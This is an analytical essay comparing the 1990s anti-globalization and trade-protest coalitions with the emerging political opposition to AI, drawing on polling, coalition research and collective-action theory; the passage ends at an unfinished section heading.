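# What the anti-globalization movement's record predicts for public opposition to advanced AI

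## The trade protests of the 1990s and today's opposition to AI

The anti-globalization movement opposed trade and investment agreements and the institutions that manage the world economy, namely the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. It consisted mostly of unions, environmentalists, consumer advocates, farmers, churches and students, and was most visible between 1993 and 2001. Many members disliked the name and preferred "global justice movement", because they objected to the terms corporations had obtained for contact across borders, not to the contact itself.

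In the United States the movement lost most of its early fights. It could not stop Congress from approving the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993 or membership of the WTO a year later, and its street protests dwindled after 2001. But by 2016 both major-party candidates for president opposed the largest proposed trade agreement. A Council on Foreign Relations review of David Lynch's book on globalization describes the two parties as disagreeing "only over how fast and how far to raise trade barriers".

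Since 2023 a coalition against AI has formed that includes several organizations from the trade protests. AI opposition here means the groups that want AI development or deployment stopped, slowed or restricted, for any reason. Will it follow the same course, with early defeats, a fading presence in the streets and a late victory through the political parties? Timing matters more for some of these groups than it did for the trade protesters. A union can still use a better trade agreement after 25 years, but a ban in the 2040s would be of little use to a campaigner who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

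### What the trade fights were about

NAFTA created a free-trade area of the United States, Canada and Mexico on January 1, 1994. It removed tariffs, which are taxes on imports, over ten years, or fifteen for sensitive products. To qualify, goods had to meet rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from the three countries. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), which briefs members of Congress, opponents argued that companies had moved production to Mexico to cut costs, American wages had come under pressure, incomes had grown more unequal, and the agreement infringed US sovereignty. The wage argument also applied to workers whose factories stayed, because an employer who can credibly threaten to relocate and ship the goods back duty-free has more bargaining power in the next contract negotiation.

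In 1995 the WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a pact that had been lowering tariffs on manufactured goods since 1948, and it had much stronger enforcement. A government that thinks another country's law breaks the trade rules can bring a complaint, and if the judges agree, the losing government must change its law or face retaliatory tariffs. In 1998 WTO judges ruled against the way the United States applied a ban on shrimp caught by methods that kill sea turtles. Environmentalists who had spent years getting such a law through Congress now had to defend it before unelected officials in Geneva.

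In an investment treaty, each government promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. Most of these treaties also let a company bring a claim directly to an arbitration panel, bypassing the national courts. NAFTA had a chapter of this kind. In 1998 Canada dropped its ban on trade in a gasoline additive and paid the American manufacturer, Ethyl Corporation, about $13 million to settle a NAFTA claim. Critics took the case to mean that a foreign company could make taxpayers pay for an environmental rule.

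Under fast track, later called trade promotion authority, Congress gives up in advance its usual power to amend trade agreements. The Congressional Research Service describes time-limited debate followed by an "up or down" simple-majority vote. Supporters argue, reasonably, that no foreign government would make concessions to a president if Congress could rewrite the deal afterwards. But the procedure left opponents with two options. They could get their demands into the deal before the president submitted it, often as a side agreement (a supplementary deal on labor or the environment), or they could try to defeat the whole deal.

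Voters who had never seen a tariff schedule could understand the protesters' complaint that decisions about jobs, food and environmental law were moving to places where ordinary political pressure had less effect.

NAFTA talks began in February 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). George H. W. Bush signed the agreement in December 1992, and Congress approved it in November 1993. The WTO opened in 1995, governments abandoned a proposed Multilateral Agreement on Investment in 1998, and protesters disrupted the WTO's Seattle meeting in 1999. China joined the WTO in 2001. Congress revived fast track in 2002 and renewed it in 2015. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country trade agreement, in 2017, and NAFTA's replacement, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), took effect on July 1, 2020. The AI events span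 less than four years. An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months and drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the newspaper Dawn. Hollywood's writers went on strike the same year. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. In October public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, and in December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026, the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September, and a round of local votes on data centers in November.

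### The groups that oppose AI

The American coalition that fought NAFTA and later trade agreements included the AFL-CIO (the main federation of US unions), environmental groups, the consumer organization Public Citizen, and family-farm and church groups. Pat Buchanan, on the Republican right, and the independent Ross Perot attacked NAFTA separately from the coalition. The signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include Ralph Nader, who founded Public Citizen, both of its current co-presidents, and the AFL-CIO's technology institute.

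Unions want contracts and laws that give them a say in how employers use AI. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, asked for both at a Capitol Hill press conference (*Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*, Miami Herald, April 2026). Unions also want states to keep their power to regulate AI. In a letter opposing a federal moratorium, the AFL-CIO (2025) counted about 40 states that had already passed AI legislation.

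Creative workers want AI companies and studios to get their consent, and pay them, before using their work or likeness. Their resistance grew during the 2023 writers' strike and continued through a wave of copyright lawsuits, according to the Wired reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *Has an AI Backlash Begun?*

Safety activists worry mainly that advanced AI could escape human control or cause mass death. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. Some ask for a freeze on developing more capable AI until rules are in place. Safety activist groups include PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter.

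Local opponents want their towns and counties to refuse or restrict data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, mostly because of the electricity, water and land these use. In *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*, law professor Aziz Huq says the opponents' November results show a "broad, national, and bipartisan reaction" and argues that the opponents need to organize on a larger scale.

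Left-wing populists want to stop a few billionaires from taking the gains from AI and making the decisions about it, while right-wing populists want to protect families, faith and American workers from Silicon Valley. The two groups met at the Pro-Human Assembly, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attended. Janssen (2026) reported in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were about to release a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. She thought it was unclear how the enthusiasm in the room would lead to action.

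Some of these groups want opposite things. Construction unions' members make a living building data centers, and Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposing sides of the issue. The conveners' priorities also differ from the public's. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 leaders to New Orleans in January 2026 for the meeting that produced the declaration. Yet the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group that signed the declaration, which found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Safety activists thus do much of the organizing for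 a movement that draws most of its support from people with other grievances.

### Lag, and who gets the credit

Lag is the time from a campaign's first organized national action to the policy change it asked for. It can be hard to decide which action counts as the first.

The lag between the first opposition to NAFTA and the agreement's end depends on the starting date. Unions and environmental groups lobbied Congress against the agreement in the spring of 1991, when President George H. W. Bush wanted fast track extended to cover the talks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing* (Sánchez García, Aparicio González et al., 2026) dates the USMCA's entry into force to July 2020, 29 years later. The lag is a little over 20 years if counted from the Seattle protests of 1999, when much of the television audience first heard of the movement. *Before Seattle* (Broad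 and Heckscher, 2003) supports an earlier start. It shows that several of the movement's leaders trained in the 1970s, in campaigns and research on multinational corporations, and it traces cross-border resistance to economic integration back to the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Counting from the 1970s gives a lag of more than 40 years, and counting from the anti-slavery campaign gives more than 200.

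The difference between the first two figures is enough to make a forecast unreliable. If AI opposition began with the 2023 pause letter and follows the trade movement's lag, policy would change in 2043 or 2052, depending on which starting date is used for the trade movement. By the definition above, 1991 is the right starting date, because opponents were acting together at the national level well before Seattle. But that definition is a convention, and others are defensible.

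The other difficulty is deciding whether a movement deserves credit for a policy. A movement wins a policy when officials would not have adopted it, or not in that form, without the movement's pressure. If officials adopt something close to the old demand for their own reasons, such as rivalry with China or a new president's instincts, the policy only follows the movement.

The unions won stronger labor terms in the USMCA, but they seem to have followed Trump's lead on replacing NAFTA at all. He opened the renegotiation in 2017 and did not need their permission. When the three governments signed the new text in November 2018, trade critics objected in a statement on Common Dreams (2018) that it would not stop the outsourcing of jobs, and pointed out that majorities in both houses of Congress would still have to approve it. Democrats had just won the House, which gave labor's allies real power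 over the final deal. In Senate testimony, Gottwald (2026), a trade specialist at the AFL-CIO, said the federation endorsed the agreement in 2019 after working with those allies to improve on a "deeply flawed" NAFTA. He was speaking for an interested party, but the governments did amend the labor terms between the signing and the ratification vote, which supports his account. It is much harder to tell whether two decades of agitation helped elect a president who wanted to renegotiate, and a good part of any forecast for AI depends on the answer.

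Campaigns to block something work faster. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Its backers later shortened it to five years, added exceptions and tied it to broadband money, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, but the Senate still voted 99–1 to strike it within two months of its first appearance. The lag defined above does not apply, because the opponents wanted Congress to leave the states alone rather than adopt a new policy, and inaction is easiest for Congress.

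### Who has compared AI with trade

Union leaders made the comparison early. At the April press conference, Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, recalled that workers had been promised millions of new jobs from NAFTA, and retraining for anyone who lost out, but got neither. He therefore called AI that eliminates the jobs that survived NAFTA "a nonstarter".

*To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compares the trade agreement with preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Tom Perriello, a former Democratic congressman from Virginia, ran for Congress again in 2026. He had planned to leave AI out of his first months of campaigning and talk about the cost of living, but voters asked him about AI at every event in the first week. He infers from this a deep divide between how ordinary people and the powerful think about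 AI. People who come to a candidate's events are not a random sample, so the anecdote is better evidence of how strongly some voters feel than of how many feel that way.

Preemption resembles NAFTA in that it moves a decision away from the level of government where local groups have the most influence. The parallel is weaker in other respects. Congress could repeal a preemption law without consulting Canada or Mexico, and the opponents of NAFTA lost their vote in 1993, while the opponents of preemption won theirs by 98 votes.

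Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in the Financial Times' *America’s coming revolt is in the ‘wired belt’*, published in spring 2026, that workers who lost their jobs to NAFTA or Chinese imports also suffered from being invisible. He expects white-collar workers to be more visible because they know how to publish, organize and lobby. Using an index of 784 occupations, his research center estimates that 9.3 million American jobs and $757 billion in annual income are at risk within five years, and projects that 57% of writers and 55% of computer programmers will be displaced. Many of the vulnerable workers live in the suburbs of swing states, which hold about a sixth of the vulnerable jobs, and he expects them to matter in the 2026 midterms and perhaps to decide the 2028 election. In a follow-up for Fortune, *The prophet of the ‘Wired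 Belt’ says capitalism is finally eating itself* (2026), he adds that metropolitan areas in the knowledge economy face 3.6 times the job loss of Rust Belt cities.

If he is right, the lag for AI should be much shorter than it was for trade. But his argument depends on several conditions. The index projects displacement and does not count layoffs, so the jobs have to be lost first. Then the people who lose them have to blame AI and put that issue ahead of all others when they vote. People hurt by trade also had more of a voice than he suggests. A laid-off machinist may have had no professional network, but his union had money, lobbyists and members in nearly every congressional district, and it still lost in 1993. Most freelance writers and programmers have no union.

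The fullest comparison is *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*, which Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, published in September 2026. As US trade representative from 2013 to 2017, he negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership over the trade coalition's opposition. Froman finds four parallels between the two debates. Both globalization and AI raise fears of mass job loss. Both spread some benefits widely while the largest gains go to a few, and the wide benefits are hard to see. He remarks that nobody walked out of Walmart giving thanks for globalization. Both reduce people's sense of control over their lives, globalization through distant supply chains and AI through software that nobody can fully explain. Both also seem inevitable. He infers that as long as people perceive the gains as going to a few individuals and companies, AI will lack the popular support it needs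 to be politically sustainable, even if it makes the country richer.

Froman's comparison of grievances is persuasive, but comparing the movements requires different evidence, because grievances do not predict when, or whether, policy will change. Resentment of trade was widespread both in 1993, when the coalition lost, and in 2016, when both presidential candidates appealed to it. By 2016, the organizations, the votes they could deliver and the state of the parties had changed.

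His claim that the shipping container and broadband drove globalization more than any trade policy does bear on what a movement can achieve. If he is right, much of globalization would have happened without the rules the trade coalition was fighting over, and even a victory in 1993 might have changed the terms on which factories moved more than the number that moved. AI opponents may have more leverage, because a small number of companies build the most capable models, in data centers that are large enough for a government to find and that a county can refuse to permit.

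## Why people oppose trade agreements and why they oppose AI

Froman's comparison of globalization and AI is based on who gains and who loses, and so is the usual explanation of opposition to trade. A trade agreement gives most people a little and takes a lot from a few, so the few have more reason to act. The economist Mancur Olson set out the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

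### A few dollars or a job

Suppose a trade agreement removes the tariff on shoes in a country of 100 million households. These numbers are invented:

| Group | How many | Gain or loss for each, first year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that buy shoes | 100 million | +$6 | +$600 million |
| Shoe workers who lose their jobs | 4,000 | −$30,000 | −$120 million |
| Shoe importers | 3 | +$30 million | +$90 million |

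The country is $570 million better off. The government could repay every worker in full and most of the gain would remain.

A shopper who spends an hour writing to her senator in favor of the agreement probably gives up time worth more than the $6 she stands to gain. A shoe worker can give up several weekends and a few hundred dollars and still come out far ahead if the agreement fails. He is still tempted to stay home, which economists call free riding, because he keeps his job if the campaign succeeds whether or not he helped. Unions get around this by collecting dues across the whole plant, and people who work side by side notice who came to the rally. Shoppers are strangers to one another and have no such organization.

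The importers can organize most easily, since only three firms have to agree on a lobbying budget. Congress therefore hears from the workers and the importers but almost never from the shoppers. The example implies that the losers will fight, but not that they will win, and in 1993 they lost.

AI fits the example less neatly because most people who fear for their jobs do not know whether they will lose them. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. If one of them puts the chance at 5% and the loss at $30,000, her expected loss is $1,500, or 250 times what the shopper gains. That gives her a motive to oppose AI, but she may share no workplace or union with others who have the same fear. The neighbors of a proposed data center are much more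 like the shoe workers, because they are few, live near each other, and can all attend the county board's hearing.

The example is a better guide to who organizes than to what the public thinks, because a few thousand shoe workers can run a formidable campaign but hardly affect a national poll. *People not Places* (Ansolabehere and Aviña, 2025) analyzed 641,955 responses to a large American election survey, collected between 2006 and 2023. The growth of Chinese imports, the loss of factory jobs and the number of petitions for trade-adjustment aid in a person's county barely predicted that person's views on trade. If material losses drove opinion, people in places hit hard by imports should have been more hostile to trade than people elsewhere. Unemployment did not predict opposition to trade, and a job in manufacturing lowered support for globalization only moderately.

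### Prices against jobs

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues in the American Journal of Political Science, examines whether people think cheaper goods can make up for lost jobs. About 6,000 people in the United States and Canada judged scenarios in which offshoring (moving work to other countries) or generative AI (software that produces text, images and code) changed both employment and prices. The researchers used a conjoint experiment, varying several features of each scenario at random to separate the effect of each one on support.

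Changes in prices moved people's support at least as much as changes in jobs did, in every scenario. Respondents also favored AI over offshoring. Support for AI fell when it came with job losses, as Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) explained in a summary for a general audience, *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*

The experiment showed respondents the price change on the screen next to the job loss, which explains why its result on prices seems at odds with the shoe example, where shoppers do nothing. A shopper would have to know what the shoes would have cost under the tariff to notice the gain. Some of the opposition to trade probably comes from people who gained from it without noticing.

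Many people do not expect a gain from AI in the first place. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 5,008 Americans in January 2026 what effects they expected from the rise of AI, and the advocacy group Climate Power published the answers in *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026). People who expected harm to the cost of living outnumbered those who expected a benefit by 17 points. The gap was 20 points for their own electric bills and 49 for the number of jobs in the country. Climate Power campaigns on the subject, and in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) the think tank ITIF criticized a Blue Rose survey on AI for testing an advertisement with the baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. That criticism applies less to the question about prices and jobs, which was plainly worded, and ITIF itself accepted that the anxiety is real. If the answers are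 roughly right, AI companies face a harder task than the supporters of NAFTA did, because they would have to persuade people that AI lowers prices before anyone could weigh that benefit against lost jobs.

The team collected the experiment's data in November 2023, when Democrats were generally optimistic about AI, even when it displaced workers, and Republicans were more skeptical. The parties have since swapped positions. In September 2026 the polling center AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results show the direction of the change but not its size. Between the surveys, a Republican president took office and opposed slowing AI down, and many voters probably adjusted their view of AI to fit their view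 of him.

### Beliefs about winners and losers

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by the same researchers, uses answers from 6,056 Americans and Canadians. Respondents said whether they expected AI to replace workers or make them more productive, and what it would do to prices, product quality and hiring. The researchers sorted them using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people whose answers follow the same pattern, and did not use age, income or party to form the groups.

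*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four groups: Substituters, who think AI replaces workers; Complementers, who think it enhances what workers can do; Skeptics; and Uncertains. Substituters slightly outnumbered Complementers, the only other group with firm views. Substituters favored taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. Complementers preferred to help people adapt through retraining programs and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

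Trade led to a similar disagreement over remedies, with governments promising to retrain workers hurt by NAFTA and unions asking for protection from imports. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that wanting a tariff makes people less interested in unemployment insurance. If the same holds for AI, a promise of retraining will win over few Substituters, because they want to keep the jobs.

In the survey, taken in the first year after ChatGPT's release, beliefs already lined up with party. The parties have since moved, so the groups may have too. The Russell Sage Foundation is funding four more waves of 2,000 people each over 18 months, in a project called *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. It is meant to show whether beliefs about AI still predict the same policy preferences as AI use spreads.

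### Who gets the blame

Economists generally attribute more of the decline in factory employment to technology than to trade, but voters have not. Wu (2021) noted in *Misattributed blame?* that when the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people in 2016 to name the country's most important problem, three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

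She then tested whether workers threatened by automation blamed trade and immigration instead. She matched respondents' descriptions of their work to occupations, and each occupation to an estimate of how likely computers were to take it over. Workers at higher risk were more opposed to free trade agreements and immigration, even after she controlled for education, party, nationalism, import competition in their industry and other influences. In one set of her estimates, workers whose jobs computers could do entirely had odds of giving a more hostile answer that were about a third higher on trade and almost half higher on immigration than workers whose jobs computers could not do.

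The same jobs may be exposed to both machines and imports, in which case these workers were right about trade. Wu therefore repeated the analysis on people whose work foreigners cannot easily do from abroad, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Those at higher risk from automation were still more hostile to trade and immigration. This is good evidence of misplaced blame, although a survey taken at one moment cannot prove that fear of automation caused the hostility.

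Wu offers several reasons why people object more to trade than to automation. Factories that move to Mexico make the news more often than machines that replace a few workers. Politicians can attack foreigners and propose simple remedies, such as a tariff or a wall. People also like what technology does for them.

AI might escape this pattern because people can direct their opposition at famous companies with billionaire owners and at large data centers, while robots in 2016 offered no comparable targets. In a survey Gizmodo covered in *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, 55% agreed that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates, nearly double the share who supported letting them profit as the free market allows. Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that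 seven in ten Americans polled by Gallup opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48% of all Americans opposed it strongly.

Data centers and the jobs lost to AI are usually in different places. A county can refuse a data center without saving any office jobs, because the company may build in the next state and its software will still do the work of a bookkeeper in the first county. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) raises a further problem. It argues that "AI" covers many unrelated technologies, and that anger at it as though it were a single agent takes attention away from the people and firms who decide how to use each one. The paper goes too far when it infers that policy on AI must therefore fail, since a legislature can define the systems it wants to regulate. But its warning about blame is sound, because a worker who resents "AI" may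 never ask which manager chose to cut her department.

Immigration and imports remain targets too. Substituters, who believe that machines replace workers, are also more likely to want less immigration. Magistro and her colleagues pointed out that in 2024 the Parti Québécois proposed automation as a way to do without immigrant labor, which gives nationalists who like that idea a reason to welcome the machines. Chaudoin and Mangini had predicted this kind of ambivalence. They argued that nationalist voters are united against imports but divided over domestic automation, because it destroys jobs but makes the country more self-sufficient. The division is now visible in the United States. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reported that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put high importance on competing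 with China.

People blame AI more directly than they blamed factory robots, but most of the evidence comes from people who have not lost anything yet. A better test would compare workers displaced by AI with similar workers who lost their jobs for other reasons, and see whom each group blames.

### Dislike and salience

A person can dislike AI without it affecting their vote. Polls that ask only for people's opinions do not measure an issue's salience, meaning how much it influences how they vote.

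In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) updates the series. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, around the arrival of ChatGPT, then stayed flat while the technology improved enormously, and was still 52% in June 2026. Among young adults, concern has continued to rise. The share of all adults who were more excited has halved since 2021, from 18% to 9%.

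People outside the United States share this pessimism. In Pew's 37-country survey, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

Eight in ten people call human control of AI very important, but they give up nothing by saying so, and the answer doesn't show that the issue is a priority for them. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published three weeks after the AP-NORC results, lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities. This is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's finding that existential risk comes last when people rank their worries about AI.

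An experiment run in late 2024 gives some idea of how few people act on their opinions about AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports on the experiment, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who saw no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% did.

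Some of that drop comes from the extra click, which would reduce signatures on any online petition. The researchers calculate that 3% would still amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. But signing a petition takes little effort, and more than nine out of ten people who said they would sign did not. Of those who did, 52% chose a petition that called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers, and 36% chose the pessimistic one.

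The researchers also showed some respondents a short statement by a fictitious politician. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic or balanced one lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, and that this helps explain why parties had avoided the subject. Results were similar in all three countries, despite their very different labor laws and welfare systems.

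The blog *Artificial Debates* takes the opposite view. It argues that dislike of AI is already broad enough for an opportunistic politician to exploit, and that "ban it" will beat careful regulation as a slogan, as "build a wall" beat managed immigration. The experiment is only weak evidence against this, because its politician had no name, party or record, and a three-paragraph survey text is a poor substitute for a campaign. It also took place before data centers became an issue in major races in 2026. Data centers may make AI matter more to voters, because complaints about electric bills are complaints about the cost of living, which voters already care about.

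### Why trade became popular as policy turned against it

American opinion on trade has moved in the opposite direction from policy. Since 1992 Gallup has asked Americans whether foreign trade is more an opportunity for growth through exports or a threat to the economy from imports. In 2008 about four in ten saw an opportunity and half saw a threat. By early 2016, when both parties' candidates were campaigning against the Trans-Pacific Partnership, almost six in ten saw an opportunity. That share rose to about seven in ten in February 2017, weeks after Trump withdrew from the agreement, and about eight in ten in 2020. It then fell to around six in ten before returning to eight in ten in early 2025, as Trump began a new round of tariffs.

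Part of the explanation is that the question sets exports against imports and does not mention factories moving abroad. Someone can think trade is good for the economy and still want the local factory to stay open. In the 2016 survey that Wu used, 70% of workers wanted the government to discourage companies from hiring abroad, and only 4% wanted it to encourage them. The conservative think tank American Compass asked whether policymakers should help areas that had lost jobs to recover or help people move to where new jobs were. Americans preferred helping the areas recover by more than two to one.

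How much people cared about trade accounts for more of it. The people who told Gallup that trade was an opportunity were mostly like the shoppers in the example, and few would have changed their vote to save a trade agreement. Opponents cared more, and some lived where elections were close.

Party loyalty also drove opposition to trade. Ansolabehere and Aviña attribute the backlash against globalization to polarization between the parties, as leaders took up the issue and voters followed, rather than to a general swing in opinion. Their data support the claim about polarization better than the claim that there was no general swing, because they compare people within each year and the questions changed between surveys. Wu's results also suggest that voters followed their leaders, since strong Republicans in 2016 opposed trade more than Democrats did, in line with their candidate's position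 and against their party's long-standing one. A party can therefore change its trade policy while average national opinion moves in the other direction, provided that its own voters go along.

Most Americans are wary of AI, while the federal government favors rapid development. Opponents of AI have a majority on their side, as supporters of trade did in 2016, and so far they have the same weakness, because most of the people who agree with them vote on other issues.

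## Who joins the coalitions and what holds them together

Most people who dislike AI will not even sign a petition about it, so organizations have to carry out the opposition, as they did with trade. In both movements these organizations had little in common and had to find a way to act together without agreeing on what they wanted.

Research on social movements defines a coalition as separate organizations pooling resources to pursue a shared goal, though their reasons for pursuing it may differ. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of this research, describes an American campaign against adulterated food in the late 19th century. Western farmers joined because they feared big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union believed that impure food led people to drink. The National Consumers' League thought women had a duty to protect the household.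 These different reasons brought in more groups than any one reason would have.

Groups like these are united by what they oppose. A trade agreement makes this easy, because everyone who opposes it wants the same result from a single vote, whether they hope for a better agreement or for none. Disagreements about alternatives surface when someone in power asks what the coalition would accept instead.

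### Coalitions for one event and coalitions that last

Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 Seattle protests. They call these event coalitions, meaning that organizations come together around a specific protest. Common interests and a common way of describing the problem were necessary but not enough. The organizations' representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and they had to make credible promises to deliver what they had offered and to settle the disputes that were bound to arise.

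Public Citizen made its promises believable by paying early. Soon after the WTO chose Seattle for its meeting, Public Citizen's trade staff reserved hotel rooms, most of a downtown youth hostel, and several churches and halls, before anyone had decided how to use them.

Levi and Murphy's conditions explain why groups join forces for a week. Van Dyke and Amos found that much of what brings groups together also keeps them together for years, including compatible beliefs, money and staff, a common threat, and people with ties to several of the groups. Lasting alliances also need trust and commitment, which partners develop by working together. Close partners need to agree on more than groups that meet for one march do, because they plan together and keep running into their differences.

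The review also shows how alliances end. A Wisconsin network of unions and environmental groups relied for ten years on staff and communications that the unions provided. It collapsed when that support shrank and disagreements grew. An American antiwar coalition dissolved after Democrats won the White House, because many members had seen Republican leaders as the problem.

The organizations that marched together in Seattle apparently did not form a joint campaign on the next big trade vote. Within months of the protests, in 2000, Congress voted on permanent normal trade relations with China, which made low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent and probably mattered more to factory workers than any other trade vote of the period. Osgood and Ro (2020), in *Trade's Progressive Opposition*, searched for every public coalition of non-business groups against American trade policy since 2000 and found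 none on the China vote. Several of the largest unions and environmental groups opposed the measure separately. A looser alliance may have existed without a public list of members. A Teamsters staff member, looking back after ten years in The Nation's *Labor's Legacy*, still counted the vote among the defeats of the "Seattle coalition".

### The trade coalition

Osgood and Ro found 5,906 groups that joined coalitions against trade agreements or for fair trade. Unions and their local branches made up 38% of them, including 877 branches of the United Steelworkers. Progressive, religious, ethnic and women's groups made up another 20%, and environmental, farm and food groups 17%. Friends of the Earth, an environmental organization, was more active than any other group, including the AFL-CIO.

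Each kind of group had its own complaint:

- **Unions** wanted to protect jobs and wages, and wanted workers abroad to have the right to organize.
- **Environmental groups** wanted to keep trade judges from weakening environmental laws. According to Buttel and Gould (2004), in *Global Social Movement(s) at the Crossroads*, many mainstream environmental groups had gone along with free-market trade policy, and their change of mind was critical to the Seattle coalition.
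- **Public Citizen** campaigned on food safety, medicines and the power that trade rules gave to corporations.
- **Family-farm groups** wanted protection from large agricultural companies. Many big exporting farms were on the other side, because they sold their crops abroad.
- **Churches** cared about human rights and poor countries' debts. On the evening before the main Seattle march, a coalition for debt relief drew 10,000 to 14,000 people, by the count of Lichbach (2002), in *Global Order and Local Resistance*.
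- **Students** campaigned against sweatshops, especially those that made clothing for their universities.

The coalitions' concern for human rights seems to have been sincere, though free traders often suspected it was a cover for protecting American jobs. Osgood and Ro counted 421 groups in coalitions against a trade agreement with Oman and 371 against one with South Korea, even though Oman threatened hardly any American factories and Korea had a large car industry. They counted 831 against the agreement with Colombia, where gunmen had killed many union members. The unions seem to have had both motives, since they were also more likely to fight an agreement when their own members faced foreign competition.

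The Citizens Trade Campaign kept these groups in touch between fights over trade agreements. *CTC Member Organizations & State Coalitions* lists 22 national members, 12 of them unions. The campaign also has affiliates in several states, including one in Oregon that the state AFL-CIO and the state chapter of the Sierra Club founded in 2004. Members could join some fights and stay out of others, so a dispute over one trade agreement did not have to end the alliance.

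The campaign also held together without agreeing on a positive goal. *About CTC* gives its purpose in 1992 as "to oppose" NAFTA, but another of the campaign's own descriptions says "to improve" it, a difference that would matter a great deal to a negotiator. When the campaign fought the Trans-Pacific Partnership, more than 1,500 organizations joined a coalition whose letters to Congress covered jobs, the environment, food safety, medicines, human rights and the power of investors. Every member could find its own complaint there without having to rank it against the others.

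The number of groups grew long after the marches had ended. Nine groups joined the coalition against fast track in 2002, 725 in 2007 and 2,229 in 2015. Some of that growth probably came from email making it easier to add a name to a letter, and older lists may be harder to find.

Unions also accounted for more than four-fifths of what groups in the anti-trade coalitions spent on lobbying about trade, based on Osgood and Ro's figures. Those groups accounted for about 60% of such spending by non-business organizations. Coalitions of this kind could survive a defeat but could not outspend their opponents, since their share falls to about 2% once business lobbying is included.

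Perot and Buchanan never joined the coalition. Perot won 19% of the presidential vote in 1992, and Buchanan ran in that year's Republican primaries. Osgood and Ro describe opposition to trade on the right as a series of flare-ups around presidential candidates, without the interest groups or steady support in Congress that the left had. They found only a few nationalist organizations in the coalitions, but their data begin in 2000 and do not cover how the right organized against NAFTA. Perot had a membership organization, United We Stand America, but it faded with his campaigns.

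A merger would have been difficult anyway, because the trade coalition included immigrant groups and churches with close ties to Latin America, and Buchanan campaigned against immigration. Osgood and Ro see the separation as a disadvantage for the nationalists. When Trump needed Congress to approve the USMCA, the nationalists had no organization to press him for more, while the unions and environmentalists could work through House Democrats.

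### Two coalitions against AI

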